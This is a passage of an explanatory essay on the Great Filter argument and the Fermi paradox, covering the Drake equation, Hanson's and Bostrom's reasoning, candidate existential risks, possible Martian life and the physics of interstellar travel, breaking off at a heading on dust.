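# The Great Filter argument about human extinction, and whether interstellar distances explain the empty sky

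## The empty sky and the idea of a Great Filter

The Great Filter is whatever makes any given lifeless planet or star system very unlikely to produce a civilisation that spreads visibly among the stars. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) inferred that it exists because nothing astronomers have seen looks settled or rebuilt, although the visible universe holds something like a billion trillion stars. So at least one step between dead matter and a spacefaring civilisation must be one that almost nothing gets past. If humanity has already passed it, we were lucky. If not, something stops nearly every civilisation that gets as far as ours, which is why Hanson, and later the philosopher Nick Bostrom, treated the empty sky as a possible warning.

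People had argued about the empty sky for decades, mostly under the name of the Fermi paradox, which is the conflict between expecting many civilisations and seeing no sign of them.

### Fermi, Hart and Tipler

In the summer of 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi had lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory with Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. On the way there they had talked about flying saucers and a New Yorker cartoon that attributed New York's missing rubbish bins to little green men. At the table Fermi suddenly asked where everybody was, and the others laughed because they understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials.

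Accounts of the rest of the conversation differ. Jones published letters from the three surviving companions in *Where Is Everybody?* (1985), and only York's describes a calculation. York recalled that Fermi worked through the chances of an Earth-like planet, of life on it, of humans given life, and of the rise and duration of high technology, and concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times. Fermi then suggested three possible reasons why none had: interstellar flight might be impossible, it might never be worth the effort, or technological civilisations might not last long enough to achieve it. York was unsure of these last remarks and told Jones to discount them, but the list is still useful because only the third reason involves a disaster. Under the first two, civilisations may still exist without travelling between stars.

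Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, took the letters to show that Fermi doubted interstellar travel but not the existence of extraterrestrials. The earliest printed use of "Fermi paradox" that Gray found is from March 1977. A reply, *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), counters that nobody knows exactly what Fermi said and that the problem does not depend on it. Gray seems right about the history, but the reply also seems right that the history does not settle why the sky looks empty.

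The argument proper dates from *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (Hart, 1975), which began with what Hart called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. Hart argued that if such beings existed elsewhere in the Galaxy, they would eventually have developed space travel and colonised the Galaxy, as humans colonised the Earth. Since they are not here, Hart concluded that they do not exist. Hart then argued against four kinds of rival explanation.

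- *Physical*: space travel is infeasible. Hart estimated travel times and fuel at a tenth of the speed of light and found neither prohibitive.
- *Sociological*: they chose not to come, or destroyed themselves first. Perhaps the inhabitants of Vega preferred spiritual contemplation in 600,000 BC, but the explanation has to hold for their descendants a thousand years later too, and for every other species in the Galaxy.
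- *Temporal*: they have not had time. Hart put the time needed to cross the Galaxy at no more than about two million years, a tiny part of its age, so this would take a remarkable coincidence.
- *They have come*, and left. Then somebody must explain why no one, in all the time available, ever stayed.

Hart concluded that we are probably the first civilisation in our Galaxy, and that an extensive search for radio messages was probably a waste of money. His reply to the sociological explanations has held up best. A habit, creed or policy can explain the empty sky only if it keeps every civilisation at home, always. This objection doesn't apply to a physical barrier, because the laws of physics apply to every civilisation. The difficulty of interstellar travel, if real, is therefore the most serious rival to Hart's conclusion.

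In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that a civilisation could explore the Galaxy without living travellers by sending self-replicating probes, uncrewed craft that build copies of themselves from material at their destination. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler (2007) later described a machine with human-level intelligence that reaches a nearby star, makes several copies of itself out of asteroids, and sends them on to further stars, where the process repeats. The senders need to build only one probe for its copies to eventually reach the whole Galaxy. Carl Sagan and William Newman objected that such machines would be too dangerous for anyone sensible to build. Tipler replied that nobody controls their biological descendants either. According to Gray, Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler in 1981 when he cancelled NASA's search programme for the following year.

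Gray also denies that this is a paradox. The argument assumes that interstellar travel is feasible, that settlers would fill the Galaxy quickly, that they would settle the Earth too, and that the Galaxy would then stay full for millions or billions of years. Any of these assumptions might be false. That is a fair objection to Hart's "therefore they do not exist", which he presents as proven. The objection is weaker against Hanson's version of the argument, which is about probabilities.

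### Nobody here, and nobody detected elsewhere

Fact A concerns this planet. The failure to detect a civilisation anywhere else is a separate fact, and Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, object to conflating the two. That failure is only as informative as the searches behind it, and radio astronomers have covered a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Fact A does not depend on such searches. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, points out that if anyone had taken over the Earth for their own purposes, we would not be here with our evolutionary history intact. But Hart himself allowed that visitors may have come and gone, and Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues note that geology could have erased the traces of a settlement in the deep past.

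If nobody can travel between stars, that is enough to explain Fact A. It doesn't explain the missing signals, because a civilisation confined to one star could still transmit for as long as it survived.

The usual name for the absence of evidence, the Great Silence, comes from Brin (1983), *The Great Silence*. It refers to the lack of any detected signal, artefact or large-scale engineering from another civilisation, so it covers both facts. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, use the term only for the failure to find anyone elsewhere. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) lists the kinds of evidence that a galaxy-spanning civilisation might have left: an artificial beacon, waste heat from engineering around stars, artefacts in the Solar System, or extraterrestrials on Earth.

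Among the possible signs of a civilisation, large-scale engineering would be visible from furthest away. A Dyson swarm, for example, is a cloud of solar collectors around a star, large enough to catch much of its light. The collectors would have to release that energy as heat, so the star would glow unusually brightly in the infrared. The Kardashev scale grades civilisations by the energy they use. Type I uses the energy available on a planet, Type II the output of a star, and Type III the output of all the stars in a galaxy. *SETI* (2015), an article on the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams, places humanity at about 0.7 on this scale.

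Astronomers can observe only our past light cone, the places and times from which light has had time to reach us. We see a galaxy a hundred million light-years away as it was a hundred million years ago. If a civilization began rebuilding that galaxy fifty million years ago, we could not see the changes yet.

### The Drake equation

The expectation that the silence disappoints usually comes from a formula. The radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote it to organise a meeting of about a dozen people at the Green Bank Observatory in November 1961, as the SETI League recounts. It estimates how many civilisations in the Galaxy are detectable at any one time:

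number of civilisations = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R | stars that form in the Galaxy each year |
| fp | fraction of those stars that have planets |
| ne | habitable planets per planetary system |
| fl | fraction of habitable planets on which life arises |
| fi | fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves |
| fc | fraction of intelligent species that send out detectable signals |
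| L | how long, in years, they remain detectable |

The first six factors multiply to give the number of new civilisations per year. Multiplying that by L, their average lifetime, gives the number that exist at the same time, as births per year times life expectancy gives the population of a town of constant size. Astronomers have a good figure for R, the rate of star formation. *Indigenizing the Drake Equation* (2026) gives about two solar masses of new stars a year. Drake considered values of 1,000 to 10,000 years for L, according to *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI* (2025). Nobody has measured the factors for life, intelligence and technology, and *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) states that the equation has no clear estimates.

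Crawford gives an example that shows why Fact A is the harder of the two facts to explain away. In it, the first six factors are set to one, so that a civilisation arises every year, and each lasts 1,000 years. About 1,000 would then exist today, around one star in a hundred million. The nearest would probably be several thousand light-years away, and our searches could easily have missed it. But one new civilisation a year also means some ten billion over the history of the Galaxy, or about one for every ten stars. If even a few of those had spread, they would have had up to four and a half billion years in which to reach the Earth.

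The Drake equation leaves out the spread of civilisations to other stars. It assumes that a civilisation stays at one star, transmits and disappears, and Hanson points out that it does not allow for the civilisation's return.

### Hanson's nine steps

Hanson replaced the snapshot with a path. It has nine steps, and he did not intend the list to be complete:

1. the right star system, including organic compounds
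2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. where we are now
9. a "colonization explosion"

Hanson's ninth step is expansion from star to star and then from galaxy to galaxy, on a scale that no single disaster could undo. The settlers could be machines rather than the species that started the expansion. Hanson expected at least some civilisations to try, because a few members of one species can move into an empty niche, whatever the rest prefer.

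The Great Filter is the combined improbability of all the steps "along the path between simple dead stuff and explosive life", as Hanson describes it. It does not have to be a single barrier. In Hanson's illustration, eleven barriers that each let through about one candidate in a hundred together let through about one in 10²². The past filter is the part of the improbability at steps humanity has already taken, and the future filter is the part still ahead.

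The definition concerns failure to expand *visibly*, and extinction is only one way to fail. A civilisation might find that settlement takes too many resources, or ban it permanently. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman, 2020) adds political systems that cannot hold together long enough, genetic decline, and physical limits on the rate of expansion. Mills and colleagues mention a suggestion from science fiction that an older species eliminates newcomers. Settlers might also build in ways that look natural from a distance. A civilisation that lived contentedly around one star for ten billion years would have failed at step nine, as would one that died in a nuclear war. Whatever the cause, it must prevent visible expansion almost without exception, since a single success could leave a visibly settled galaxy.

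### N, p and q

In *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, Verendel and Häggström (2015) describe the path from planet to visible civilisation with three numbers. N is the number of potentially life-supporting planets in the observable universe, perhaps 10²². The probability that one of them produces a civilisation at humanity's present level is p, and the probability that such a civilisation goes on to become visible across the universe is q. A past filter would therefore mostly mean a low p, and a future filter a low q. Drake's estimate covered only the Milky Way, but this one covers the whole observable universe because a civilisation able to cross between galaxies, or to rebuild one, would be visible beyond its own galaxy.

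The expected number of visible, expanding civilisations is the product Npq. We see none, so Npq cannot be very large. If the planets are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no such civilisation is about e^(−Npq), which is 37 per cent when Npq is 1, 5 per cent when it is 3, and about one in 22,000 when it is 10.

This limits the product pq but doesn't determine p or q separately. If N is 10²² and Npq is at most about 1, then pq is at most about 10⁻²². If one planet in a hundred gets as far as we have, there are 10²⁰ civilisations at our stage, and q can be at most about 10⁻²⁰, so practically none of them ever expands. If p is 10⁻¹², there are ten billion such civilisations, and q can still be at most about one in ten billion. But if p is 10⁻²², we should expect just one civilisation at our stage in the observable universe, and q can take any value up to 1. In that case, we could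 infer nothing about our prospects from the empty sky.

A small q does not necessarily mean a small chance of survival. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's potential. Extinction on Earth would be both an existential catastrophe and a failure at step nine. But humanity would also fail at step nine if it flourished around the Sun for a long time and could never reach the stars, and few people would call that a catastrophe. Conversely, if our own machines destroyed us and then settled the Galaxy, humanity would be extinct even though the filter had not prevented expansion. Predicting human extinction from a silent sky therefore requires showing that p is not tiny and that most civilisations that fail to expand die out.

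## How the empty sky becomes a warning about extinction

Neither Hanson nor Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, numbered his premises, but the argument they share has five.

1. *Many starting places.* The observable universe has a vast number of planets on which a civilisation might arise, many of them much older than the Earth.
2. *No visible expansion.* None of them has produced an expanding civilisation that we can see.
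3. *Expansion is feasible, and somebody would attempt it.* A civilisation somewhat more advanced than ours could spread between the stars, and out of many such civilisations at least one would.
4. *Our past steps were not improbable enough.* The past filter is too small to explain the silence, so many civilisations have reached our stage.
5. *We are not special.* We have no reason to think ourselves luckier than the others at our stage.

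The first three premises imply that there is a Great Filter. If the fourth is also true, a large part of the filter lies between our stage and visible expansion. The fifth then implies that humanity will almost certainly fail there too.

Bostrom uses the third premise to infer extinction from a failure to expand. He argues that a surviving civilisation has good reason to expand, since most of the matter and energy it could use lies off its home planet. If surviving civilisations expand and none has expanded, then none has survived. The argument therefore uses the third premise twice, once to show that there is a filter and once to show that the filter causes extinction.

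Neither Hanson nor Bostrom asserts the fourth premise. Hanson thought that most of the filter probably lay in the evolution of life and intelligence, and Bostrom hoped it did. They claim only that the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the worse our prospects are.

Few people dispute the first premise, that there are many starting places. The section on what astronomers have ruled out tests the second. The sections on crossing between two stars and on settling a galaxy test the third, and a later section works out whether the difficulty of interstellar travel removes the warning. The sections on our own evolution and on the unknown odds of life address the fourth, and the section on our own existence and early date bears on the fifth.

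Even a small share of the filter would be dangerous if it lay ahead of us. Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, measured the shares logarithmically, by dividing up the exponent. If one star in 10²⁰ gets through the whole filter and a tenth of the exponent belongs to the future, our chance of expanding is one in 10², or 1 per cent. If the filter is one in 10²² and half the exponent lies ahead, the chance is one in 10¹¹. The future share would have to be as small as about a hundredth to give us better than even odds, roughly 60 per cent.

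### Disasters with no track record

We can't estimate the risk of human extinction by counting past cases, as an insurer can with house fires. We could never discover a catastrophe in our own past that permanently wiped out life on Earth, because we would not be here to discover it. Several authors have claimed that this biases risk estimates based on the historical record, but Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that it does not. Either way, the historical record contains little about technologies that nobody has built yet.

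The argument interests people who study existential risk because other civilisations would supply cases that human history lacks. If ten billion civilisations had reached our stage and none had expanded, their failures would count for more than our impression that nuclear deterrence or laboratory safety is working. Hanson concluded that if our prospects are bleak, at least one of the familiar disaster scenarios must be much more probable than it looks.

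The evidence has two weaknesses. It would show that something stops civilisations, but not what. Also, nobody has observed any of these ten billion civilisations. We infer them from the premise that our past steps were fairly easy, so the track record is only as reliable as that premise.

### Why the disaster must have almost no exceptions

A danger can be quite likely to kill us and still be a poor candidate for the Great Filter. Bostrom requires that it plausibly destroy virtually all sufficiently advanced civilisations. Asteroids and supervolcanoes fail this test because they strike at random. They might destroy many civilisations, but some would escape and could go on to settle the universe. Ordinary collapse also fails. A civilisation that fell like Rome a thousand times, and took a thousand years to recover each time, would lose a million years, but some planets are billions of years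 older than ours.

Hanson's blog post *Two Types of Future Filters* adds that an external disaster would have great difficulty killing all life on a planet. The Earth has gone so long without such an event that one in the next million years is unlikely, and a million years seems plenty of time to start expanding into space. Killing all humans would be much easier, but the filter applies to planets rather than to individual species, and the Earth may stay habitable for another 1.5 billion years. If the improbable steps were over by the time animals appeared, another intelligent species might evolve after humans died out and give the planet a later chance at expansion.

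The empty sky is no reason to raise our estimate of the danger from asteroids, though they are no less dangerous than we thought. We still have to base that estimate on craters and telescope observations.

Alexander (2014), in *Don't fear the Filter*, applied the same test to man-made disasters, arguing that global warming or nuclear war might end many civilisations, but hardly 999,999,999 in every billion. Hanson had thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage avoids such a fate, and even that would explain only six of some 22 powers of ten. Alexander's objection works well against any single disaster. It is weaker against a series of them, because the chances of surviving each one multiply, as they do for Hanson's eleven barriers. But anyone proposing such a series has to identify several dangers that are nearly always fatal, and avoiding one must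 not also protect a civilisation from another.

Bostrom thought the best candidate for a Great Filter in our future was a technology that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers and that almost always leads to disaster. Unlike an asteroid, such a technology could destroy nearly all advanced civilisations, because the laws of nature are the same everywhere and curious species will tend to discover the same things. His examples of existential risks include engineered pathogens, nanotechnological weapons, high-energy physics experiments and hostile superintelligent AI.

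### A million people who could end the world

Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, quantified one such candidate. He estimated that only about two people today, the leaders of the United States and Russia, have the means to end civilisation, but that biotechnology could give that power to thousands or millions. He expected every technological species to develop it, because any species that evolved would have something like genetic diseases and would want to cure them, and the techniques for curing such diseases could also be used to cause them.

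The model has two parameters. E is the number of actors who could end civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year, whether by malice or by accident. The actors are independent, and the first use is fatal. The probability that a civilisation is still there after y years is therefore

(1 − P)^(E × y), which is close to e^(−E × P × y) when P is small.

If a million actors each have a one in a billion chance per year of destroying their civilisation, the yearly risk is about one in a thousand. At that rate, half of all civilisations would be gone in about 700 years. After 80 such half-lives, or roughly 56,000 years, only one in 10²⁴ would remain. So a modest constant risk can produce a filter of the required size in a very short time by astronomical standards.

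The figure of a million is not absurd. Sotos searched the medical database PubMed and found more than 1.5 million author names on papers about genetic techniques over eight years. About 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more papers. He acknowledged that far fewer people were engineering organisms. There are no data for P.

The weak point is the assumption that the risk lasts. Sotos recommended treating each planet of a dispersed civilisation as a separate civilisation, since one attack need not kill them all. Suppose then that the danger ends once a civilisation has dispersed. The proportion that escapes depends on how long dispersal takes after the dangerous technology appears. At a yearly risk of one in a thousand, it works out as follows:

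| Years needed to disperse | Proportion that escapes |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90 per cent |
| 300 | 74 per cent |
| 700 | 50 per cent |
| 10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 51,000 | about 1 in 10²² |

Hanson thought that small self-reproducing interstellar craft might be possible within a few centuries. If so, most civilisations in this example would escape and there would be almost no filter. For the model to explain the silence by itself, the yearly risk multiplied by the years of exposure must be about 51. That would require either that dispersal takes tens of thousands of years or that the yearly risk is far higher than one in a thousand.

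Spreading to new settlements can protect a civilisation even if each one stays as dangerous as the home planet. Suppose each settlement has a one in a thousand chance of dying in any year and founds a new one every 500 years on average. Settlements then appear twice as fast as they disappear, and a civilisation that starts with one has an even chance of never dying out. Sotos accepted that such growth would require a different model, but set this possibility aside partly because the Galaxy is not full. That reasoning is circular, because the model was supposed to explain why the Galaxy is empty.

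Differences between civilisations also weaken the result. Sotos pointed out that differences between the actors within a civilisation increase the risk, since one person determined to destroy it is enough. But if one civilisation in a million found a way to cut its yearly risk to one in a million, nearly all of those civilisations would still exist after 56,000 years. About one in a million of all civilisations would then survive, instead of one in 10²⁴. Sotos doubted that anything short of perfect surveillance could reduce the risk to zero, but it only has to be very low. His model also leaves out recovery. It counts a civilisation as finished once it can no longer communicate across space, although Bostrom's point about Rome applies to such a civilisation too.

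### Falling birth rates

In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) proposed a newer candidate for the filter, which is that intelligent species stop having enough children to replace themselves. The replacement rate for humans is about 2.1 births per woman. Dougan projected that the world average would fall to 1.5 by 2100 and level off at about 1.35. On this projection, the population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084, falls to about a billion by 2300, and drops below 10,000 around the year 3000. If the world average fell to 0.6, which Dougan gives as South Korea's current rate, the population would reach 10,000 in 2434.

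He gave four reasons to expect the same on other planets. An intelligent species would be at the top of its food chain, so it would not need many offspring. It would learn to keep its infants alive, invent contraception, and eventually become comfortable enough to prefer other things to raising children. All four are plausible for many species, and the proposal has the advantage that the safest and richest civilisations would be the most exposed.

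Low fertility still does badly on Bostrom's condition. To cause extinction, it would have to keep every group within the species below replacement for centuries, on nearly every inhabited planet. A community of 10,000 people that retained its children and grew by 1 per cent a year would have about 210 million members after a thousand years, whatever the rest of the species did. Hanson made the general point in 1998 that the creatures whose purposes lead to the most reproduction end up dominating the future.

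Dougan considered a rebound, in which life gets worse as the population falls and people start having more children again. He called this possible but without evidence, and noted that no advanced economy has ever reversed a falling birth rate. That should caution demographers who assume that rates will recover soon. But the record covers only decades in a few dozen societies, and for the filter to work, the same pattern would have to hold for a thousand years in perhaps billions of them.

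The decline is also slow, so a rich civilisation would have several centuries to launch a self-replicating probe, which would not need a growing population to support it. Dougan answered that machines would remain tools and stop once their makers were gone. He also inferred from the empty sky that machines will never become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonising the universe. But a machine doesn't have to be conscious to copy itself, and the inference works only if every other explanation of the silence is wrong.

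### Why life on Mars would be bad news

Bostrom wrote that "dead rocks and lifeless sands" on Mars would lift his spirits. If life had started independently on two planets of the same solar system, its origin could hardly be a rare accident, and so could not explain the empty sky. One or more later steps would have to be improbable, possibly steps still ahead of us. We cannot infer from our own existence how often life begins, because every observer lives on a planet where it did, however rare such planets are. Mars can provide evidence because we would be here to look at it whether or not it had ever had life.

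The size of the shift depends on what one believed before. For illustration, someone who thinks the filter is a single step might give a 60 per cent probability to the origin of life, 20 per cent to the development of complex cells and animals, 10 per cent to the evolution of tool-using intelligence, and 10 per cent to something ahead of us. Finding independent microbes on Mars would rule out the origin of life and raise the probability that the filter is ahead from 10 to 25 per cent. Finding independent animals would also rule out the development of complex cells and animals, and raise it to 50 per cent. Bostrom likewise argued that the more complex the life, the worse the news for us. He thought that fossils of something like a vertebrate would be "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover".

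The inference holds only if the life arose independently. Rocks travel between planets, and Hanson observed that if one had carried microbes from Earth to Mars, or from Mars to Earth, we would learn little from the discovery. The inference also assumes that disaster, rather than the difficulty of travel, keeps civilisations at home.

NASA may already have found signs of ancient life on Mars. In July 2024 its Perseverance rover drilled a sample, named Sapphire Canyon, from a spotted rock beside an ancient river valley. In September 2025 NASA announced that the sample contained a potential biosignature, meaning something that life may have produced but that needs more evidence. JPL's *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025) called it the mission's best candidate for signs of ancient microbial life. On Earth, similar spots form when microbes digest organic matter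 in buried sediment, according to CP24's *NASA may already have proof life once existed on another planet* (2026). But the minerals in the sample can also form without life, as FBC News' *NASA rover finds potential sign of ancient life* (2025) notes. In *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*, Inyama (2026) reported a later find of organic molecules that could also have formed with or without life.

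Only laboratories on Earth can settle the matter, and the sample is still inside the rover. NASA and the European Space Agency had planned to fetch it, but the cost rose to $11 billion and NASA ended the programme in 2025. Smith (2026), in *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*, reported in November that a NASA team would spend a year from January 2027 looking for alternatives. China plans to launch its own sample-return mission, Tianwen-3, in 2028 and to have Martian rocks on Earth in 2031, though not the ones Perseverance collected. Even a positive result would leave open whether life on Mars arose independently of life on Earth. Until the sample is tested, the find is a reason to raise the probability of Martian life somewhat, and the probability of a future filter by less.

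### Which discoveries would be good news

Hanson (2021), in *Seeing ANYTHING Other Than Huge-Civ Is Bad News*, extended the reasoning to other discoveries. The journalist Dylan Matthews had suggested that if UFOs were alien probes, this would be a hopeful sign, since somebody would have got well past our stage. Hanson replied that the visitors would have survived longer than we have but still not filled the sky with anything visible, so whatever prevents visible expansion would lie beyond their stage and therefore ahead of us. He added that they might also be here to stop us.

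| Discovery | What it implies about the filter | News for our expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Independent life below our level | smaller past filter, same total | bad |
| A civilisation above our level, but not visible on a large scale | more of the same total lies ahead | bad |
| Wider and closer searches that still find a dead universe | larger total | bad |
| A huge, visible civilisation | smaller total | good |
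| Calculations showing that we are about to expand irreversibly | smaller future filter | good |

What a failed search implies depends on what it could have found. The third row therefore only seems to contradict Bostrom, who thought that finding nothing was good news, and Hanson himself, who wrote in 1998 that failed searches for radio signals would be encouraging. Civilisations at about our level could send radio signals, so the absence of signals suggests that few planets get this far, which raises our estimate of the past filter. A failed search for rebuilt galaxies raises our estimate of the total filter but doesn't show where the civilisations stopped, so some of the increase may lie ahead of us.

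Hanson ranked the news by what it implies about our chances of becoming big and visible. Someone who only wants humanity to survive might be rather comforted to discover long-lived but inconspicuous neighbours.

### Precautions that others have already tried

Hanson thought that a large future filter would justify unusual sacrifices. Humanity might protect its ecosystems even if that substantially slowed economic growth, take extra care with physics experiments that could conceivably destroy the world, and build refuges like Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona that might let a few people outlive a disaster. He hoped that knowing about the filter would improve humanity's chances of survival.

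Shulman (2012), in *Future filter fatalism*, gave a reason to doubt this. He began with a story used by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there. Whichever city the man picks, his choice is evidence that Death will be there. Shulman argued that precautions against a future filter have the same problem. If we adopt one, then civilisations like ours have probably adopted it too, and nearly all of them failed anyway.

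Suppose again that ten billion civilisations have reached our stage, that one in a thousand built refuges, and that none has expanded. Then ten million civilisations built refuges and still failed to expand, so refuges can hardly raise the chance of expansion above about one in ten million. Noticing the Great Filter doesn't help either, since anyone who looks at an empty sky for long enough can think of it. Shulman held that we could expect a precaution to work only if we were very confident both that it is good on its merits and that we are highly unusual in adopting it.

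This favours strange and expensive precautions over cheap and obvious ones, but a precaution does not protect us just because it is strange. Suppose humanity switched on a transmitter powerful enough for every civilisation in the Galaxy to notice and durable enough to run for a billion years. We have detected no such transmitter, so we would have done something that few others, if any, ever did. That might be evidence that we are not typical and so may not share the usual fate, but the transmitter would not make a pandemic or a war any less likely.

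Shulman's reply applies only if the filter is ahead of us. If it is behind us, there may never have been other civilizations to try refuges, so we can't infer that refuges failed elsewhere. We should then expect a refuge, a vaccine stockpile or an arms treaty to work as well as its ordinary merits suggest. The silence therefore gives less practical guidance than Hanson hoped, because the more confident we are that a filter lies ahead, the less we should expect from the precautions it seems to call for.

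## What it takes to cross between two stars

The third premise of the argument is that a civilisation somewhat more advanced than ours could spread between the stars. The hard travel hypothesis denies this, holding that interstellar travel or settlement is so difficult that almost no civilisation spreads, however long it survives. This is a strong claim, because a trip that stays beyond us for another thousand years would still be possible for civilisations millions of years older than ours.

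### Distance and energy

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light-years away, or about 40 trillion kilometres. New Horizons, the probe that flew past Pluto in 2015, is leaving the Solar System at 13.6 kilometres per second, or 0.0045 per cent of the speed of light, according to Heavens-Above's *Spacecraft escaping the Solar System*. At that speed, it would take about 94,000 years to travel as far as Proxima Centauri. The Parker Solar Probe, the fastest spacecraft so far, has reached 687,000 kilometres per hour (NASA, 2025), or 0.064 per cent of light speed, which would shorten the trip to about 6,700 years. But it reaches that speed only by falling close to the Sun, and loses most of it on the way back out.

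Wall (2026) reported in *Nonprofit wants to launch 80,000-year mission to Alpha Centauri in 2029* that the Fermi Explorer Mission plans to send a small probe towards Alpha Centauri, the system that includes Proxima. It would carry at least a kilogram of payload, cost less than $15 million and take about 80,000 years to arrive.

To arrive within a human lifetime, a ship has to travel at about a tenth of light speed, which makes the trip 42 years long. Suppose it weighs 1,000 tonnes, a little over twice as much as the International Space Station. Its kinetic energy is then

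½ × 10⁶ kg × (3 × 10⁷ m/s)² = 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules, or 450 exajoules.

The world's total energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. The ship would therefore need as much energy as humanity uses in about nine months, even with a perfect engine and without stopping at its destination.

A smaller ship needs less energy. The philosopher Nick Beckstead's 2014 review of the feasibility of interstellar settlement cites an estimate by the science fiction author Charles Stross for one astronaut in a two-tonne capsule. Getting the capsule up to a tenth of light speed and back down would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ joules, equal to five days of the world's electricity in 2007.

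Energy use has grown for centuries, so these amounts might be modest for a later civilisation. Tom Murphy objected that such growth cannot continue on Earth, because the waste heat would boil the oceans within several hundred years. Beckstead replied that Murphy's own graph allows roughly a hundredfold increase before the planet warms much, and that a ship could leave from interplanetary space. If the energy supply were a hundred times today's, the 1,000-tonne ship would use less than three days of it.

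### Why stopping costs more than starting

A rocket moves by throwing material backwards, and it has to carry that material with it. Most of the early fuel therefore goes into pushing the later fuel. If u is the speed of the exhaust and Δv is the change in the rocket's speed, then

starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(Δv/u).

Each time a rocket's target speed rises by an amount equal to its exhaust speed, its starting mass must be multiplied by about 2.7. Chemical exhaust leaves at about 4.5 kilometres per second, so for a chemical rocket to reach a tenth of light speed, the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass would have to be a number with nearly 2,900 digits. Sceptics of interstellar travel are therefore right about chemical rockets. The writer Ed Regis, arguing that the stars are out of reach, estimated that the necessary propellant would have the mass of Jupiter, but the true figure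 is far larger.

Nuclear reactions allow a much faster exhaust. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated about 4 per cent of light speed for fission, 8 per cent for fusion and 57 per cent for antimatter. At such speeds the equation takes its relativistic form, in which c is the speed of light:

Δv = c × tanh[(u/c) × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)].

A laser or an electromagnetic gun at the home star can launch a ship without travelling with it. At the far end there is no such machine, so the first ship to arrive has to slow itself down, and the launcher has to accelerate the braking fuel along with everything else. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a ship that weighs 1,000 tonnes after stopping from a tenth of light speed would have to set out at about 3,300 tonnes with fusion, or 12,500 tonnes with fission. Launching the fusion version would take two and a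 half years of the world's energy, compared with nine months for a 1,000-tonne ship without braking fuel. If the ship also used its rocket to speed up, the mass ratios for speeding up and stopping would multiply, giving a starting mass of about 10,800 tonnes for fusion and 157,000 for fission.

Some ways of braking may need less fuel. A magnetic sail, for example, would slow a ship without using fuel, by pushing against the magnetic field of the galaxy it was entering. Armstrong and Sandberg left magnetic sails out of their calculations to keep the results conservative.

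### A settler that weighs 30 grams

The surest way to reduce the fuel needed is to send something very light. To find out whether self-replicating probes could cross between galaxies, Armstrong and Sandberg needed to know how small such a probe could be. They assumed that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature and automate any task a person can perform.

Their upper limit was a design that Robert Freitas published in 1980, with a payload of 500 tonnes that would take 500 years to copy itself. They used living things as a guide to the lower end. The smallest acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns. They thought the software and blueprints would add no more than a few grams, since DNA stores about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram. They settled on a payload of 30 grams, including an AI and manipulator arms.

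The table gives the launch mass needed to bring 30 grams to rest at the destination. The masses for the three higher speeds are Armstrong and Sandberg's, and the first row applies their exhaust speeds to a slower probe.

| Cruising speed, as a share of light speed | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.38 kg | 0.10 kg | 0.04 kg |
| 50 per cent | 31 tonnes | 20 kg | 0.08 kg |
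| 80 per cent | 32 million tonnes | 13.6 tonnes | 0.21 kg |
| 99 per cent | 2.9 × 10²⁴ tonnes | 1.3 billion tonnes | 3.2 kg |

A fission probe would need a mass greater than Jupiter's to stop from 99 per cent of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore assigned feasible speeds of 50 per cent of light speed to fission engines, 80 per cent to fusion and 99 per cent to antimatter.

The fast probes depend on very good engines. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that the fission rocket would burn 90 per cent of its fuel, and called this perhaps their least conservative assumption. If it burned only half, the mass would rise from 31 tonnes to about 3,400. At a tenth of light speed, the mass would rise only from 0.38 to 0.9 kilograms. They also assumed that fuel makes up 95 per cent of the rocket. That leaves about one kilogram for everything else in a 20-kilogram fusion probe, and it is hard to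 see how anyone could build a fusion engine that small.

The acorn is weaker evidence than it seems, because it grows in soil, air and water that other organisms have spent billions of years preparing, while a probe would have to make its parts out of an asteroid. Nobody has built a machine of any size that can do this. But the case for settlement doesn't depend on a 30-gram machine. Freitas's 500-tonne payload, with a fusion rocket to stop it from a tenth of light speed, would have a launch mass of about 1,600 tonnes. Getting it up to that speed would take as much energy as the world now uses in about fifteen months. That would be a huge project for us, but not for a civilisation that used a hundred times as much energy.

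### Dust

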